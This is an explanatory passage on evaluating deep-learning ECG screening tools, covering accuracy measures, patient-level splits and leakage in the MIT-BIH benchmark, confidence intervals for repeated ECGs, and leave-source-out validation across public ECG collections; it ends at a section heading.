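# Testing AI Electrocardiogram Screening Before Clinical Use: What Retrospective Evaluation Can and Cannot Show

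## How an ECG screening tool is built and tested

An electrocardiogram (ECG) records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. It takes about ten seconds and costs little, and doctors order it for chest pain, for palpitations, before operations and at ordinary check-ups. Since the late 2010s, researchers have used large archives of these recordings to train deep neural networks, programs that learn statistical patterns from examples instead of following hand-written rules. Some of the resulting tools flag patients who may have a heart disease that doctors do not normally diagnose from an ECG. The flag gives the doctor a reason to order a better test, most often an ultrasound scan of the heart.

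Developers usually test such a tool by retrospective evaluation, in which they run it on existing ECG recordings and compare its results with the patients' recorded diagnoses. The method is quick, can cover tens of thousands of people, and puts no patient at risk because it doesn't affect their care. How much it establishes depends on where the diagnoses came from, which patients the records include, and what a hospital needs to know before using the tool.

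### Visible rhythms and hidden disease

Each heartbeat starts as an electrical impulse in the right atrium, one of the heart's two upper chambers. The impulse spreads over both atria and then activates the ventricles, the two lower chambers, which pump blood out of the heart. On the tracing, activation of the atria appears as a small bump (the P wave), activation of the ventricles as a tall spike (the QRS complex), and recovery of the ventricles as a broader hump (the T wave).

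A standard ECG has 12 leads, each showing the heart's electrical activity from a different direction. *Translational maturity of artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography varies across cardiovascular diseases* (Chen, Huang and Hou, 2026) describes the leads as projections of one electrical source. They overlap so much that eight of them determine the other four. At a common rate of 500 measurements a second, ten seconds of eight leads gives 40,000 numbers, which are the network's input.

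A trained reader can see some diagnoses directly on an ECG. In atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm of the heart's upper chambers, the P waves are missing and the beats come at uneven intervals. A program that reports atrial fibrillation reads the tracing as a cardiologist would, but faster, and a panel of cardiologists can check its answers against the same tracing.

Ejection fraction is the percentage of its blood that the left ventricle pumps out with each beat, and a low value means a weak heart muscle. A weak ventricle may leave signs on the ECG, such as unusually high or low voltages or the marks of an old heart attack. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiography from scientific research to clinical application* that these signs hint at the cause of heart failure but are not enough to diagnose a weak ventricle. In 2019, Attia and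 colleagues showed that a neural network could nevertheless identify many such patients, including people without symptoms. Even cardiologists' long-standing written criteria for a structural disease can miss most cases. Lin and colleagues report that the criteria for a thickened left ventricle detect only 6.9% to 22.4% of the people who have one.

The difference matters for testing because every test of accuracy needs a reference standard, the test or review that decides whether a patient has the disease. Expert readers are a sensible reference standard for a rhythm that anyone with training can see, but a poor one for a disease of the heart's structure. Barboza, Ramirez-Teran and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence-Based Electrocardiography for the Detection of Heart Diseases*, point out that using expert readers this way is circular, because the study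 measures agreement with the readers, and a model can agree with them very well while adding nothing to the detection of disease.

### From archive to model

Hidden disease has to be confirmed or ruled out by a test other than the ECG. This is usually an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the chambers and valves in motion and lets the examiner measure the ejection fraction. Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, call it the best method for the purpose, but too costly and too dependent on skilled staff for mass screening. These limits are the reason to screen first with a cheaper test.

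Developers search a hospital's records for patients who had both an ECG and an echocardiogram within a chosen time window. They then use the echocardiogram to label each ECG, for example as 1 if the ejection fraction was 40% or lower and 0 if it was higher. The cutoff and the time window both affect the result. Studies use cutoffs of 35%, 40% or 50%. A wide window yields more pairs, but the heart may have changed between the two tests. Barboza and colleagues often could not tell from the published reports how long the interval had been.

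Training then fits the network to the labels. For each ECG the network computes a score *p* between 0 and 1, and the training program compares it with the label *y*, typically by means of the loss

−[*y* ln *p* + (1 − *y*) ln(1 − *p*)].

When a patient has the disease, a score of 0.9 adds about 0.1 to the loss, while a score of 0.1 adds about 2.3. The program adjusts the network's weights, often millions of them, to reduce the average loss, and repeats this over the whole collection many times.

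Nobody specifies which features of the tracing the network should use. It may rely on real effects of the disease, but Chen and colleagues warn that it may also exploit shortcuts, such as the make of the recording device, a hospital's signal filters or the patient's other illnesses. Lin and colleagues note that networks can also estimate age and sex from an ECG. Part of a good result may therefore come from recognising patients whose age and sex make the disease more likely.

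A network can also fit the peculiarities of its training examples, so developers divide the data into three parts. They use the training data to fit the weights, and the tuning data to choose between versions of the model and decide when to stop training. (Many papers call the tuning data the validation set, but it is unrelated to external validation.) They leave the test data untouched until the end. All recordings from one person should go in the same part, which is called a patient-level split, because a model trained on some of a person's recordings may do better on that person's other recordings than on a stranger's. The test data then come from held-out patients, whose recordings the developers did not use for training or tuning.

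### Measures of accuracy

The model produces a score, but a doctor needs a yes-or-no answer, so developers set a threshold, the score above which the tool flags a patient. Every patient in the test data then falls into one of four groups.

Realistic numbers help here. Barboza and colleagues combined five studies of low ejection fraction and arrived at a sensitivity of 86% and a specificity of 79%. The share of patients with the disease ranged from 6.0% to 15.6% across those studies. For 1,000 patients, 100 of them with a low ejection fraction, those averages give this table:

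| | Low ejection fraction | Ejection fraction not low | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 86 true positives (TP) | 189 false positives (FP) | 275 |
| **Not flagged** | 14 false negatives (FN) | 711 true negatives (TN) | 725 |
| **Total** | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The usual measures are all ratios of these counts:

- Prevalence, the share of the tested group that has the disease: (TP + FN) / all patients = 100 / 1,000 = 10%.
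- Sensitivity, the share of people with the disease whom the tool flags: TP / (TP + FN) = 86 / 100 = 86%.
- Specificity, the share of people without the disease whom the tool does not flag: TN / (TN + FP) = 711 / 900 = 79%.
- Positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who have the disease: TP / (TP + FP) = 86 / 275 = 31%.
- Negative predictive value (NPV), the share of unflagged people who do not have the disease: TN / (TN + FN) = 711 / 725 = 98%.

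In this example, about two of every three flagged patients would go for a scan that finds no low ejection fraction. The NPV is 98%, but 90% of the group did not have the disease to begin with. Accuracy, the share of all patients whom the tool classifies correctly, is even easier to misread, because it is 79.7% here and a tool that never flagged anyone would reach 90%. PPV and NPV also change with prevalence, so a hospital cannot assume that values from one group of patients will hold in another.

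Moving the threshold to miss fewer cases causes more false alarms. Among the studies that Barboza and colleagues pooled, König's in Germany and Thambiraj's in the United States tested models that separated sick from healthy patients equally well overall. König's threshold gave a sensitivity of 82% and a specificity of 77%, while Thambiraj's gave 92% and 65%. Among the 1,000 patients above, Thambiraj's threshold would find ten more people with the disease than König's but raise 108 more false alarms. Which is better depends on how many scans the hospital can perform and how much harm a missed case does, neither of which is captured by measures of accuracy.

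The overall separation that those two models shared is the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 − specificity for every possible threshold. The area beneath it equals the chance that the model scores a random patient with the disease above a random patient without it, with a tie counting as half:

AUROC = P(*S*₁ > *S*₀) + ½ P(*S*₁ = *S*₀),

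where *S*₁ is the score of a patient with the disease and *S*₀ that of a patient without it. The 100 sick and 900 healthy patients of the table form 90,000 pairs, and an AUROC of 0.90 would mean that the model ranks 81,000 of them correctly. Coin-flipping scores 0.5. Researchers like the AUROC because it does not depend on a threshold. A clinic has to work at one, however, and the AUROC alone does not reveal how many flags or missed patients to expect there.

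The AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies of disease. If a well-calibrated model gives 200 patients a probability of 20%, about 40 of them should have the disease. Halving every probability from this model would not change the ranking of patients, and so would not change the AUROC, but it would make every patient's stated risk wrong. A doctor needs a well-calibrated model to tell a patient that their risk is one in five.

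### What a hospital needs to know first

These measures describe how one tool performs on one group of patients. Seven questions need answers before clinical use, and they require different kinds of study.

| Question | Study that can answer it |
|---|---|
| Does the tool work on new patients? | Retrospective evaluation on held-out patients, after a patient-level split |
| Does it work at new hospitals? | External validation, on stored or newly collected recordings |
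| Does it work at the real prevalence? | A study of consecutive patients of the kind the tool will screen, without adding extra cases |
| Does it work in people nobody had referred for tests? | A prospective study that gives the reference test to flagged and unflagged people alike, whether or not a doctor had asked for it |
| Does it work in the live workflow? | A silent trial |
| Does it change clinicians' decisions? | A randomised trial that counts tests, diagnoses and treatments |
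| Does it improve patients' health? | A randomised trial large and long enough to count deaths, hospital admissions or other events that patients feel |

External validation means testing an unchanged model on patients from institutions that supplied no training data. In a prospective study, researchers fix the plan first and then follow patients as they arrive. Chen and colleagues rightly insist on distinguishing the two, because a team can do external validation entirely with stored recordings, or run a prospective study in the hospital that built the model.

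A tool's sensitivity can fall at a new hospital even when its AUROC changes little, so AUROC alone can hide the problem. Lin and colleagues list a study by Liu's team of outpatients without known heart failure, in which the AUROC was 0.984 at the developers' own site and 0.945 at an outside site, but sensitivity dropped from 92.6% to 63.6%. The published figures imply that only about one in 200 patients at the outside site had the disease, so the drop in sensitivity is based on few cases.

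Researchers can estimate prevalence from stored recordings if they include every eligible patient in turn. Many instead use a case–control design, in which they select sick and healthy patients separately and so set the prevalence themselves. People who were never referred by a doctor are harder to study, because the archive holds no echocardiogram to serve as their reference standard. Collecting new data does not necessarily solve this problem. If a prospective study scans only the patients whom the tool flags, researchers can calculate the PPV but not the sensitivity, because they do not know how many unflagged patients have the disease.

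In a silent trial, researchers run the tool on patients during routine hospital care but hide its output from the staff treating them. According to *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, a 2026 review, this adds to external validation by showing whether the inputs arrive reliably, whether missing data follow a different pattern in real time, and whether delays or the number of alerts make the tool impractical. Some recordings lack a lead or are too noisy for the model to process, and Chen and colleagues point out that excluding them from the calculation inflates the reported accuracy.

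*The silent trial*, a 2022 paper about a model for detecting blocked kidneys in infants, reports that the model's area under the curve fell from 0.90 in development to 0.50, no better than chance, in its first silent trial. The infants' ages, the side of the affected kidney and the image format had all shifted. After the team corrected for these changes, the figure recovered to between 0.85 and 0.91. This result from a kidney imaging model does not show how often ECG tools fail in the same way. Calling a test a silent trial also does not guarantee that it is rigorous. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) describes a worldwide review that found silent trials varied enormously in their methods and measures.

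A silent trial cannot show how doctors respond to the tool's flags, because they never see them. Doctors may well ignore them. Lin and colleagues cite research in which clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of computer alerts of various kinds. To measure the tool's effect, researchers need a comparison group, and the cleanest way to get one is to randomly assign patients or care teams to care with or without the tool, so that the groups differ only by chance and the tool. Even in a randomized trial, an increase in diagnoses would not by itself show that patients live longer or stay out of hospital, because those outcomes depend on what treatment follows and how well it works.

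### How much of the evidence is retrospective

Most of the published research sits near the top of that table. Barboza and colleagues searched four databases through March 2026 for studies that tested an AI reading of the ECG against a reference standard. Of the 20 studies they included, 13 were retrospective, three were prospective, three were case–control studies, and one enrolled only patients with the disease, so it could not estimate specificity. The three prospective studies enrolled only 529 of the 155,442 patients, or about one in 300.

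The reviewers judged 13 of the 20 studies to be at high risk of bias and only three at low risk, all of which concerned low ejection fraction. Elhussain, Abdalla and colleagues (2026) found similar problems in a larger review of 108 studies, *Artificial intelligence in electrocardiogram interpretation for cardiovascular diagnosis and risk prediction*. Most of the studies were retrospective and used data from public benchmark collections or a single hospital. Common faults included a lack of external validation, unclear separation of training and test data, and inconsistent reporting of calibration.

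Both reviews concentrate on how well models perform, so neither is suitable for counting trials of the tools' effect on care. Lin and colleagues looked for such trials and found 11 publications: six randomised trials, three non-randomised comparisons, and two later cost analyses of trials already on the list. For low ejection fraction, the best-studied of the hidden diseases, Ahmed and colleagues found three randomised trials with 37,467 participants. They repeated the search in September 2026 and found no new trials, though two more were under way.

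Testing has gone further for some diseases than for others. According to Chen and colleagues, screening for low ejection fraction has reached randomised trials of its effect on care, and screening for hypertrophic cardiomyopathy, an inherited thickening of the heart muscle, has reached prospective use in several health systems. The strongest evidence they found for detecting valve disease, and for predicting atrial fibrillation from a normal rhythm, was external validation.

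Trials that measure patients' health are the rarest. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular care* (Ong, Ang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 31 randomised trials of AI for the heart and circulation, covering scans and phone apps as well as ECGs. Twenty-two reported a significant benefit on their main measure, but most of those measures were of the process of care, such as the time needed to acquire an image.

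## The MIT-BIH heartbeat benchmark: the same person in training and test data

A retrospective evaluation can show that a tool works on new patients only if no test patient also appears in the training data. The MIT-BIH benchmark, an old collection of labelled heartbeats, shows how much a careless division of the data can inflate a result. Cardiologists can judge these beats from the tracing itself, so the main concern is how researchers divide the data.

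### The database and two ways to divide it

*MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database* (Moody and Mark, 2005) describes 48 recordings from 47 people. Each lasts about half an hour and has two channels instead of the usual 12 leads. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) and Boston's Beth Israel Hospital took them from about 4,000 day-long recordings the hospital made between 1975 and 1979. They picked 23 excerpts at random and chose another 25 for their uncommon but clinically important arrhythmias, or abnormal heart rhythms. A program first labelled the beats. Two cardiologists then independently corrected every recording and settled their disagreements by consensus, producing about 110,000 labelled beats.

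The MIT-BIH database came out in 1980 as the first generally available test set for arrhythmia detectors, and researchers still rely on it. *A Systematic Review of ECG Arrhythmia Classification* (Silva, Silva and colleagues, 2025) covers 122 papers from 2017 to 2024, most of them chosen for their high citation counts. Of the 122 papers, 96 used MIT-BIH. Many papers also follow a standard from the Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation, which sorts beats into five classes but does not specify how to divide them between training and test data.

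The easiest way to split the MIT-BIH data is to pool all the beats, shuffle them and put, say, 80% in the training set and the rest in the test set. Because each person contributes about 2,000 beats, this beat-level split puts almost everyone in both sets.

de Chazal, O'Dwyer and Reilly (2004), in *Automatic classification of heartbeats using ECG morphology and heartbeat interval features*, divided whole recordings instead. They left out four recordings of people with pacemakers and put the other 44 into two sets of 22, which later papers call DS1 and DS2. They used DS1 to choose among 12 versions of their classifier and DS2 to test the one they had chosen. According to Silva and colleagues, the team began by separating odd-numbered from even-numbered recordings and then swapped some to balance the classes, with this result:

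| Class of beat | What happens in the heart | Beats in DS1 | Beats in DS2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | The impulse starts above the ventricles at the expected time (the class includes some conduction faults) | 45,866 | 44,259 |
| Supraventricular ectopic | An early impulse starts above the ventricles | 944 | 1,837 |
| Ventricular ectopic | An impulse starts in the ventricles, usually early | 3,788 | 3,221 |
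| Fusion | A normal and a ventricular impulse activate the ventricles together | 415 | 388 |
| Unknown | The cardiologists could not classify the beat | 8 | 7 |

On DS2, the 2004 classifier had a sensitivity of 75.9% and a specificity of 95.3% for supraventricular ectopic beats. Its PPV was only 38.5%, because fewer than 4% of the beats in DS2 belong to that class. This PPV would not carry over to a clinic, because PPV depends on prevalence. Moody and Mark warn against using the database to estimate the prevalence of arrhythmias, since more than half its recordings were chosen because they contain unusual ones.

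### One network, two results

*DeepArrhythmia* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) presents a heartbeat classifier built around a language model. An appendix reports results under both divisions for an older convolutional network, one of the paper's comparison models. With a random split, the network's sensitivity (which the paper calls recall) was 90.0% for supraventricular ectopic beats and 87.5% for fusion beats. With DS1 for training and DS2 for testing, it was 9.7% and 0.5%. DS2 contains 388 fusion beats, so the network found about two of them.

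Overall accuracy would have hidden most of this failure. In the paper's main comparison, the same kind of network has a micro-F1 of 0.839 on DS2. Micro-F1 equals accuracy when every beat gets exactly one label. A classifier that labeled every beat in DS2 normal would score higher, at 0.89.

The 2004 classifier reached 75.9% on new people with features that its designers had specified by hand, so 9.7% is not the best that anyone can do. Recognising individuals does not explain the whole gap, because a random split also lets the network train on about twice as many people, which matters a great deal for rare beats. PhysioNet's *MIT-BIH Arrhythmia Database Directory* lists only 30 fusion beats in the first 28 recordings, out of 803 in the whole database. A network that trains on DS1 therefore learns what fusion beats look like from very few people. Whatever the mix of causes, the 90.0% did not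 predict how this network would perform on new people.

Silva and colleagues list another network that its developers tested both with and without the same patients in the training and test data. When they separated the patients, its accuracy fell from 99.48% to 88.34% and its PPV fell from 98.83% to 48.25%. Such comparisons are unusual. Only 37 of the 122 papers in the review kept patients separate, so differences between published accuracies will often reflect how the data were divided.

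### Recognising the person instead of the disease

Recording 119 in the directory shows how the inflation arises. It comes from a 51-year-old woman who had 444 ventricular ectopic beats in half an hour, annotated as uniform, meaning they all have the same shape. A random 80/20 split would put about 355 of them in the training data and 89 in the test data. A network that had memorised the shape could label the 89 correctly without having learned anything about ectopic beats in other people.

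A person's ECG stays recognisable for much longer than one sitting. Scagnetto (2026), in *ECG Biometrics with ArcFace-Inception*, trained a network to tell people apart by their 12-lead ECGs and tested it on 20,716 other patients of the same health service in Trieste, Italy. Given one ECG, the network picked another from the same person as the closest match 95% of the time, although consecutive recordings were at least 30 days apart. It succeeded 83% of the time with patients from Boston and 69% with patients from Atlanta, where it had to search through more people and recordings from other equipment. When the two ECGs were five years apart, the figures were 64% and 56%. *Learning Cardiac Features* (2026) also notes that identification gets much harder over days to years. A random split of MIT-BIH has no such gap, because each person's training and test beats come from the same electrodes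 in the same half hour.

Recognition pays off even more when the label belongs to the person and not to the beat. A patient with a weak heart muscle will usually have the same label on every ECG from the same few months, so a network that can identify the patient already has the answer. Two recent studies from outside cardiology put a size on the effect for labels of this kind:

- *Quantifying Methodological Inflation in Clinical Machine Learning* (2026) tested a model that detects Parkinson's disease from voice recordings. The AUROC was 0.892 when the recordings of one person could fall on both sides and 0.693 when they could not.
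- Ifat, Mridul and Bhuiyan (2026), in *Patient-wise evaluation of sleep-disorder classifiers on the CAP Sleep Database*, re-ran published methods that classify sleep disorders from overnight recordings. Balanced accuracy, the average of the sensitivities for the different classes, had ranged from 0.680 to 0.991. With separate patients it ranged from 0.177 to 0.415.

Researchers can test whether a model has learned to recognise people. *Beyond Participant-Level Cross-Validation* (2026) credits the method to Chaibub Neto and colleagues, who built on earlier work by Saeb's team. Researchers shuffle the diagnoses among the people but keep all of one person's recordings under the same label, then train and test the model again with a recording-level split. Shuffling breaks any link between the recordings and the disease, so if the model still does better than chance, it must be recognising individuals.

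### One man on both sides

DS1 and DS2 share no recording, but they do share a patient. The database has 48 recordings from 47 people, and the two recordings from the same person are divided between the sets, with 201 in DS1 and 202 in DS2. The directory describes both as coming from a 68-year-old man taking the same four drugs, and says the two excerpts come from the same analog tape. Moody and Mark confirm that this is one person and advise putting both recordings on the same side of the split. Papers still routinely describe DS1 and DS2 as sharing no patient, and Li and colleagues call the division "subject-disjoint".

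This has little effect on the results. Recording 202 contains 2,136 of the 49,712 test beats, or about 4%, and 55 of the 1,837 supraventricular ectopic beats. Even if a model found all 55 only because it had trained on the same man, that would raise its sensitivity for that class by at most three percentage points, far less than the 80-point gap that Li and colleagues found.

The error has lasted for more than 20 years, though. Silva and colleagues mention it and still describe the two sets as coming from entirely different people. *Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks as Lightweight Hardware Classifiers* (2026) lists recording 201 for training and 202 for testing, as the 2004 scheme did. Moving or dropping one recording would fix the problem, but it would make new results slightly harder to compare with two decades of old ones. If the error can persist in a collection of 48 recordings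 with a public directory, a team with a million hospital ECGs can't assume that separate files mean separate patients.

### Less visible routes for leakage

Leakage occurs when information from the test data influences how a model is built. Splitting heartbeats at random is its crudest form, but there are subtler ones.

Hospital patients often have many ECGs. *PACE-ECG* (Cavarra, Lovatelli and colleagues, 2026) uses an archive of 800,035 ECGs from 161,352 patients, or about five each. The archive comes from Beth Israel's successor hospital and is part of the MIMIC-IV database. Splitting such an archive by recording would put many patients in both the training and test data. Splitting it by patient requires reliable identifiers, which are not always available. Scagnetto's study excluded about 40% of the 1.14 million recordings in the Trieste archive because their patient numbers were missing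 or invalid.

Public collections also differ in whether they identify patients. *Wolff-Parkinson-White Detection at 471:1 Class Imbalance* (2026), a study of a rare extra electrical connection in the heart, combined two of them. The German collection PTB-XL identifies its patients, so the researchers could keep its 2,930 repeat recordings with the same patients' first recordings. The Chinese collection Chapman-Shaoxing-Ningbo has no patient identifiers, and the part from Ningbo may contain repeats, so the researchers searched for near-identical tracings among the patients with the condition. They found none, but acknowledge that this check can miss two ECGs taken from the same person years apart.

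Some public databases reuse recordings from older ones. PhysioNet's *Brno University of Technology ECG Signal Database with Annotations of P Wave* contains 50 two-minute excerpts from three existing databases, including MIT-BIH. The MIT-BIH Noise Stress Test Database consists of MIT-BIH recordings with added noise. A team that trained on MIT-BIH and tested on either of these could believe it had validated its model externally when it had tested on some of the same patients it trained on.

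**Choosing on the test data.** Leakage can also happen when no patient appears in both the training and test data, if a team uses the test results to choose a model. Suppose a team tests 20 versions of a model on 100 patients with the disease, and every version has a true sensitivity of 80%. Each measured sensitivity would have a standard error of 4 percentage points. If the versions made independent errors, the best measured sensitivity would average about 87%, and a team that reported only that version would overstate its sensitivity by about 7 points. Versions of one model share many of their errors, so the overstatement is usually smaller, but the bias is always upward. Choosing a threshold on the test data has the same effect.

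Separate tuning data prevent this. Li and colleagues set aside a tenth of their training subjects to choose a confidence threshold, and fixed it before the test. In the Wolff-Parkinson-White study, the researchers ran their finished system once on the final test set. Only 14 of the 6,713 recordings in that set showed the condition, so each one detected or missed changed sensitivity by about 7 percentage points. If the researchers had tuned the system on that set, a few lucky choices could have changed the result substantially. No single team can solve a related problem with DS2. Its 22 recordings have been public for decades, and anyone designing a new classifier can read which earlier designs did well on them.

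**Pretraining on the test patients.** Many recent ECG models learn in two stages. In pretraining, a network learns general features of the ECG from a very large archive, often without diagnoses. Developers then train a small additional network to turn those features into a prediction. They may separate training and test patients correctly in this second stage but forget that pretraining used recordings from all of them.

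PACE-ECG is a clear example because its developers report the overlap in full. They pretrained a network on the whole archive of 800,035 ECGs and then used it to predict death and heart failure after a heart attack. For this second stage, they assigned about 64% of the heart attack patients to training, 16% to tuning and 20% to testing, with no patient in two groups. But all the test patients had also been in the pretraining data. This overlap matters because the pretraining rewards the network for giving similar features to two ECGs taken from the same patient within 60 days, which partly trains it to recognise patients.

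It is hard to tell how much the overlap helped. Pretraining did not use the deaths or the later heart failure diagnoses, so the network could not simply memorise the answers. Cavarra and colleagues also tested the model on two groups outside the pretraining archive, from Boston and Atlanta. For death, the AUROC was 0.788 on the internal test and 0.769 and 0.732 on the outside groups. For heart failure, it was 0.731 internally and 0.779 and 0.787 on the outside groups. The groups differed in their patients and in how long the hospitals had followed them, so comparing these scores cannot isolate the effect of the overlap. The outside results are still the better evidence of how the model would perform on new patients. The same caution applies widely, because developers commonly use this archive for pretraining, as Berger, Prakah-Asante and colleagues (2026) note in *Position*, a critique of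 ECG benchmarks.

### Why repeated ECGs make results look too certain

Even without leakage, a test set that includes several ECGs from the same patient can make results look more precise than they are. Researchers normally report a confidence interval, a range that allows for chance in which patients were tested. The usual formulas assume that each ECG is independent evidence, but a tool that misses the disease on one of a patient's ECGs will probably miss it on the others.

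To see how much this matters, score each ECG 1 if the tool classifies it correctly and 0 if it does not. Let σ² be the variance of a single score, and let *r* be the correlation between the scores of two ECGs from the same patient. The average score over one patient's *m* ECGs then has the variance

(σ² / *m*) × [1 + (*m* − 1)*r*].

If the ECGs were independent, *r* would be 0 and the variance would be σ²/*m*. The factor in square brackets is the design effect, which is how many times larger the variance is because of repeated ECGs from the same patients. Dividing the number of ECGs by the design effect gives the effective sample size, the number of independent ECGs that would give the same variance.

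Take 10,000 ECGs from 2,000 patients, five from each, with *r* = 0.5:

1 + (5 − 1) × 0.5 = 3, and 10,000 / 3 ≈ 3,300.

The test set is as informative as about 3,300 independent ECGs, so the correct confidence interval is √3, or about 1.7, times as wide as the usual formula gives. If all these patients had the disease and the tool flagged 86% of the ECGs, the usual formula would give a 95% interval for sensitivity of 85.3% to 86.7%, but the correct interval would be 84.8% to 87.2%. Collecting more ECGs from the same 2,000 people would narrow the interval only slightly, because the effective sample size cannot exceed 2,000 / 0.5 = 4,000.

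DS2 has about 2,260 beats per recording, so even a weak correlation of 0.1 between beats from the same recording gives a design effect of about 227 and makes its 49,712 beats equivalent to about 220 independent ones. Li and colleagues report that DeepArrhythmia reaches a macro-F1 of 0.593 on MIT-BIH, with a 95% interval of 0.583 to 0.603. Macro-F1 combines sensitivity and PPV and gives each class of beat equal weight. The interval is very narrow for a test on 22 recordings, particularly when one of the classes comes almost entirely from a few people. An interval that accounted for which people were sampled would very probably be much wider.

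The design effect is useful for a rough estimate, but it needs a value for *r* and assumes that every patient has the same number of ECGs. Resampling by patient avoids both problems. A computer draws patients at random from the test set, with replacement, until it has as many patients as the original set, so some appear more than once and others not at all. It draws patients rather than individual ECGs because drawing ECGs would treat those from the same patient as independent. It then calculates the AUROC or sensitivity from all the ECGs of the patients drawn, and repeats the procedure perhaps 2,000 times. The middle 95% of the results forms the confidence interval.

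*Quantifying Methodological Inflation* resampled by person when it compared its two ways of dividing the voice recordings. The difference in AUROC was 0.200, with an interval from 0.087 to 0.330, so the inflation was very likely real, but its size is very uncertain. Even resampling by person gives a rough answer with only a couple of dozen people, as in DS2. A simpler solution for larger archives is to test on one ECG per patient, as Cavarra and colleagues did by keeping only the first ECG after each heart attack. Many studies give no confidence intervals for their main results, including 43% of the 28 papers on general-purpose ECG models that Berger and colleagues surveyed.

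### What a clean patient-level split establishes

To keep the split clean, researchers have to trace every recording to a person and assign each person to the training, tuning, or test data before any training begins, including pretraining. Shuffling a list of patient numbers is not enough. They also have to choose the model and threshold on the tuning data, run the test once, and calculate the uncertainty by patient.

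Even then, the training and test patients come from the same place, so a shortcut such as the make of the recording device works equally well in both groups but may fail at another hospital. The split also doesn't change how patients were selected, how common each condition is in the archive, or any gaps in the diagnoses.

If a tool flags 86% of the held-out patients with a low ejection fraction, its developers can rule out that it did so by memorizing those individuals. The tool must have used patterns in the ECG that carry over from one person to another. The 86%, with its confidence interval, is a fair estimate of the tool's sensitivity in further patients whom the same hospital would select, record and diagnose in the same way.

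## Public ECG collections from several hospitals: new patients are not new hospitals

A hospital that adopts a tool usually differs from the hospital that supplied the training data in its patients, recording machines and diagnostic habits. With public ECG collections from several countries, researchers can measure how much these differences matter by training a model on some collections and testing it on another. *Empirical investigation of multi-source cross-validation in clinical ECG classification* (Leinonen, Wong and colleagues, 2024) reports one of the most systematic of these comparisons.

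### Five sources and two ways to hold data out

The team combined 103,438 12-lead ECGs from five sources, most of which cover more than one hospital:

| Source | Origin | ECGs used | Mean age | Labelled sinus rhythm | Atrial flutter : atrial fibrillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chapman-Shaoxing and Ningbo | Two hospitals in China | 43,814 | 58 | 19% | 8,060 : 1,780 |
| CPSC | 11 hospitals in China | 6,110 | 63 | 15% | 54 : 1,374 |
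| Georgia | Emory University Hospital, US | 8,892 | 61 | 20% | 186 : 570 |
| PTB and PTB-XL | Germany and other European countries | 21,348 | 60 | 85% | 74 : 1,529 |
| Shandong | Shandong Provincial Hospital, China | 23,274 | 50 | 72% | 99 : 675 |

Leinonen and colleagues trained four kinds of model to recognise sinus rhythm (the heart's ordinary rhythm) and 16 other findings, such as atrial fibrillation, that a trained reader can see on the tracing. Two were neural networks, a convolutional ResNet and a transformer, which relates distant parts of a recording to one another. The other two, logistic regression and XGBoost (which combines many decision trees), used 20 measurements from a single lead plus the patient's age and sex.

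Cross-validation is a way of testing on all the data without testing a model on its own training examples. In ordinary K-fold cross-validation, researchers shuffle the data and cut them into K equal parts. They train on all but one part, test on the remaining part, repeat this until every part has served as the test, and average the K results. In leave-source-out cross-validation, each part is one whole source. The main experiment compared the two methods:

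1. Set one source aside, for example Shandong, to stand in for a new hospital.
2. Pool the other four sources and run ordinary 4-fold cross-validation on them.
3. Run leave-source-out cross-validation on the same four sources, training on three and testing on the fourth in turn.
4. Train a final model on all four sources and measure its AUROC at Shandong.
5. Subtract that AUROC from each of the two estimates to get their errors.

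The team repeated these steps, setting aside each of the five sources in turn. Each round of cross-validation trains a new model, so the results estimate how well a method of building models works. Makers submitting evidence to regulators instead test one finished device at outside hospitals.

### How far the estimates were from the truth

A positive error means that the estimate was too optimistic. The mean error μ measures bias, and the standard deviation σ measures how much the error varied from one unseen source to another. The root mean square error, √(μ² + σ²), combines the two. These are the results for AUROC averaged over the diagnoses:

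| Model | Ordinary: mean error (SD) | Leave-source-out: mean error (SD) | Ordinary: combined error | Leave-source-out: combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | +0.112 (0.113) | −0.006 (0.137) | 0.159 | 0.137 |
| Transformer | +0.040 (0.026) | −0.030 (0.034) | 0.048 | 0.045 |
| Logistic regression | +0.047 (0.041) | +0.001 (0.045) | 0.062 | 0.045 |
| XGBoost | +0.068 (0.033) | +0.004 (0.026) | 0.076 | 0.026 |

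Ordinary cross-validation overestimated the performance of all four models, even though the training data came from four sources. When the models were trained on a single source, 5-fold cross-validation also overestimated the average AUROC at the other four sources in 19 of 20 combinations of model and training source. For the ResNet, the overestimate ranged from 0.013 when trained on the Georgia data to 0.071 when trained on the Shandong data.

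Repeat patients explain little of this. Four of the five sources came without patient identifiers, so the team could not keep each person's recordings together. But the fifth, from Shandong, has them, and 93% of its recordings come from patients with only one recording.

Leave-source-out cross-validation removed most of the bias, but its errors usually varied more. A short calculation shows why. Suppose a model scores *a*ᵢ at source *i* when that source is unseen, and the five scores average *ā*. If training on three sources works about as well as training on four, the leave-source-out estimate for source *i* is the average of the other four scores, (5*ā* − *a*ᵢ)/4. Its error is then

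(5*ā* − *a*ᵢ)/4 − *a*ᵢ = 1.25 × (*ā* − *a*ᵢ).

The leave-source-out estimate is too high for a difficult source, because it averages only the easier ones, and too low for an easy source. Ordinary cross-validation gives nearly the same estimate whichever source is set aside, so its errors vary only as much as the scores. The standard deviation of the errors should therefore be about 1.25 times as large with leave-source-out as with ordinary cross-validation. The actual ratios were 1.22 for the ResNet and 1.31 for the transformer, but only 1.09 for logistic regression and 0.79 for XGBoost.

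The same formula averages to zero over the five sources, so the design nearly guaranteed a small mean error. The remaining error mostly reflects the loss in performance from training on three sources instead of four, which was noticeable only for the transformer. The experiment is strong evidence that ordinary cross-validation overestimates performance on new sources. It is weaker evidence that leave-source-out cross-validation would be unbiased for a sixth source, particularly one unlike the first five, since more than 70% of the recordings come from China. Even a good estimate of average performance leaves a hospital unsure of its own result, because most of the variation comes from real differences between sources.

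### What changes from one hospital to another

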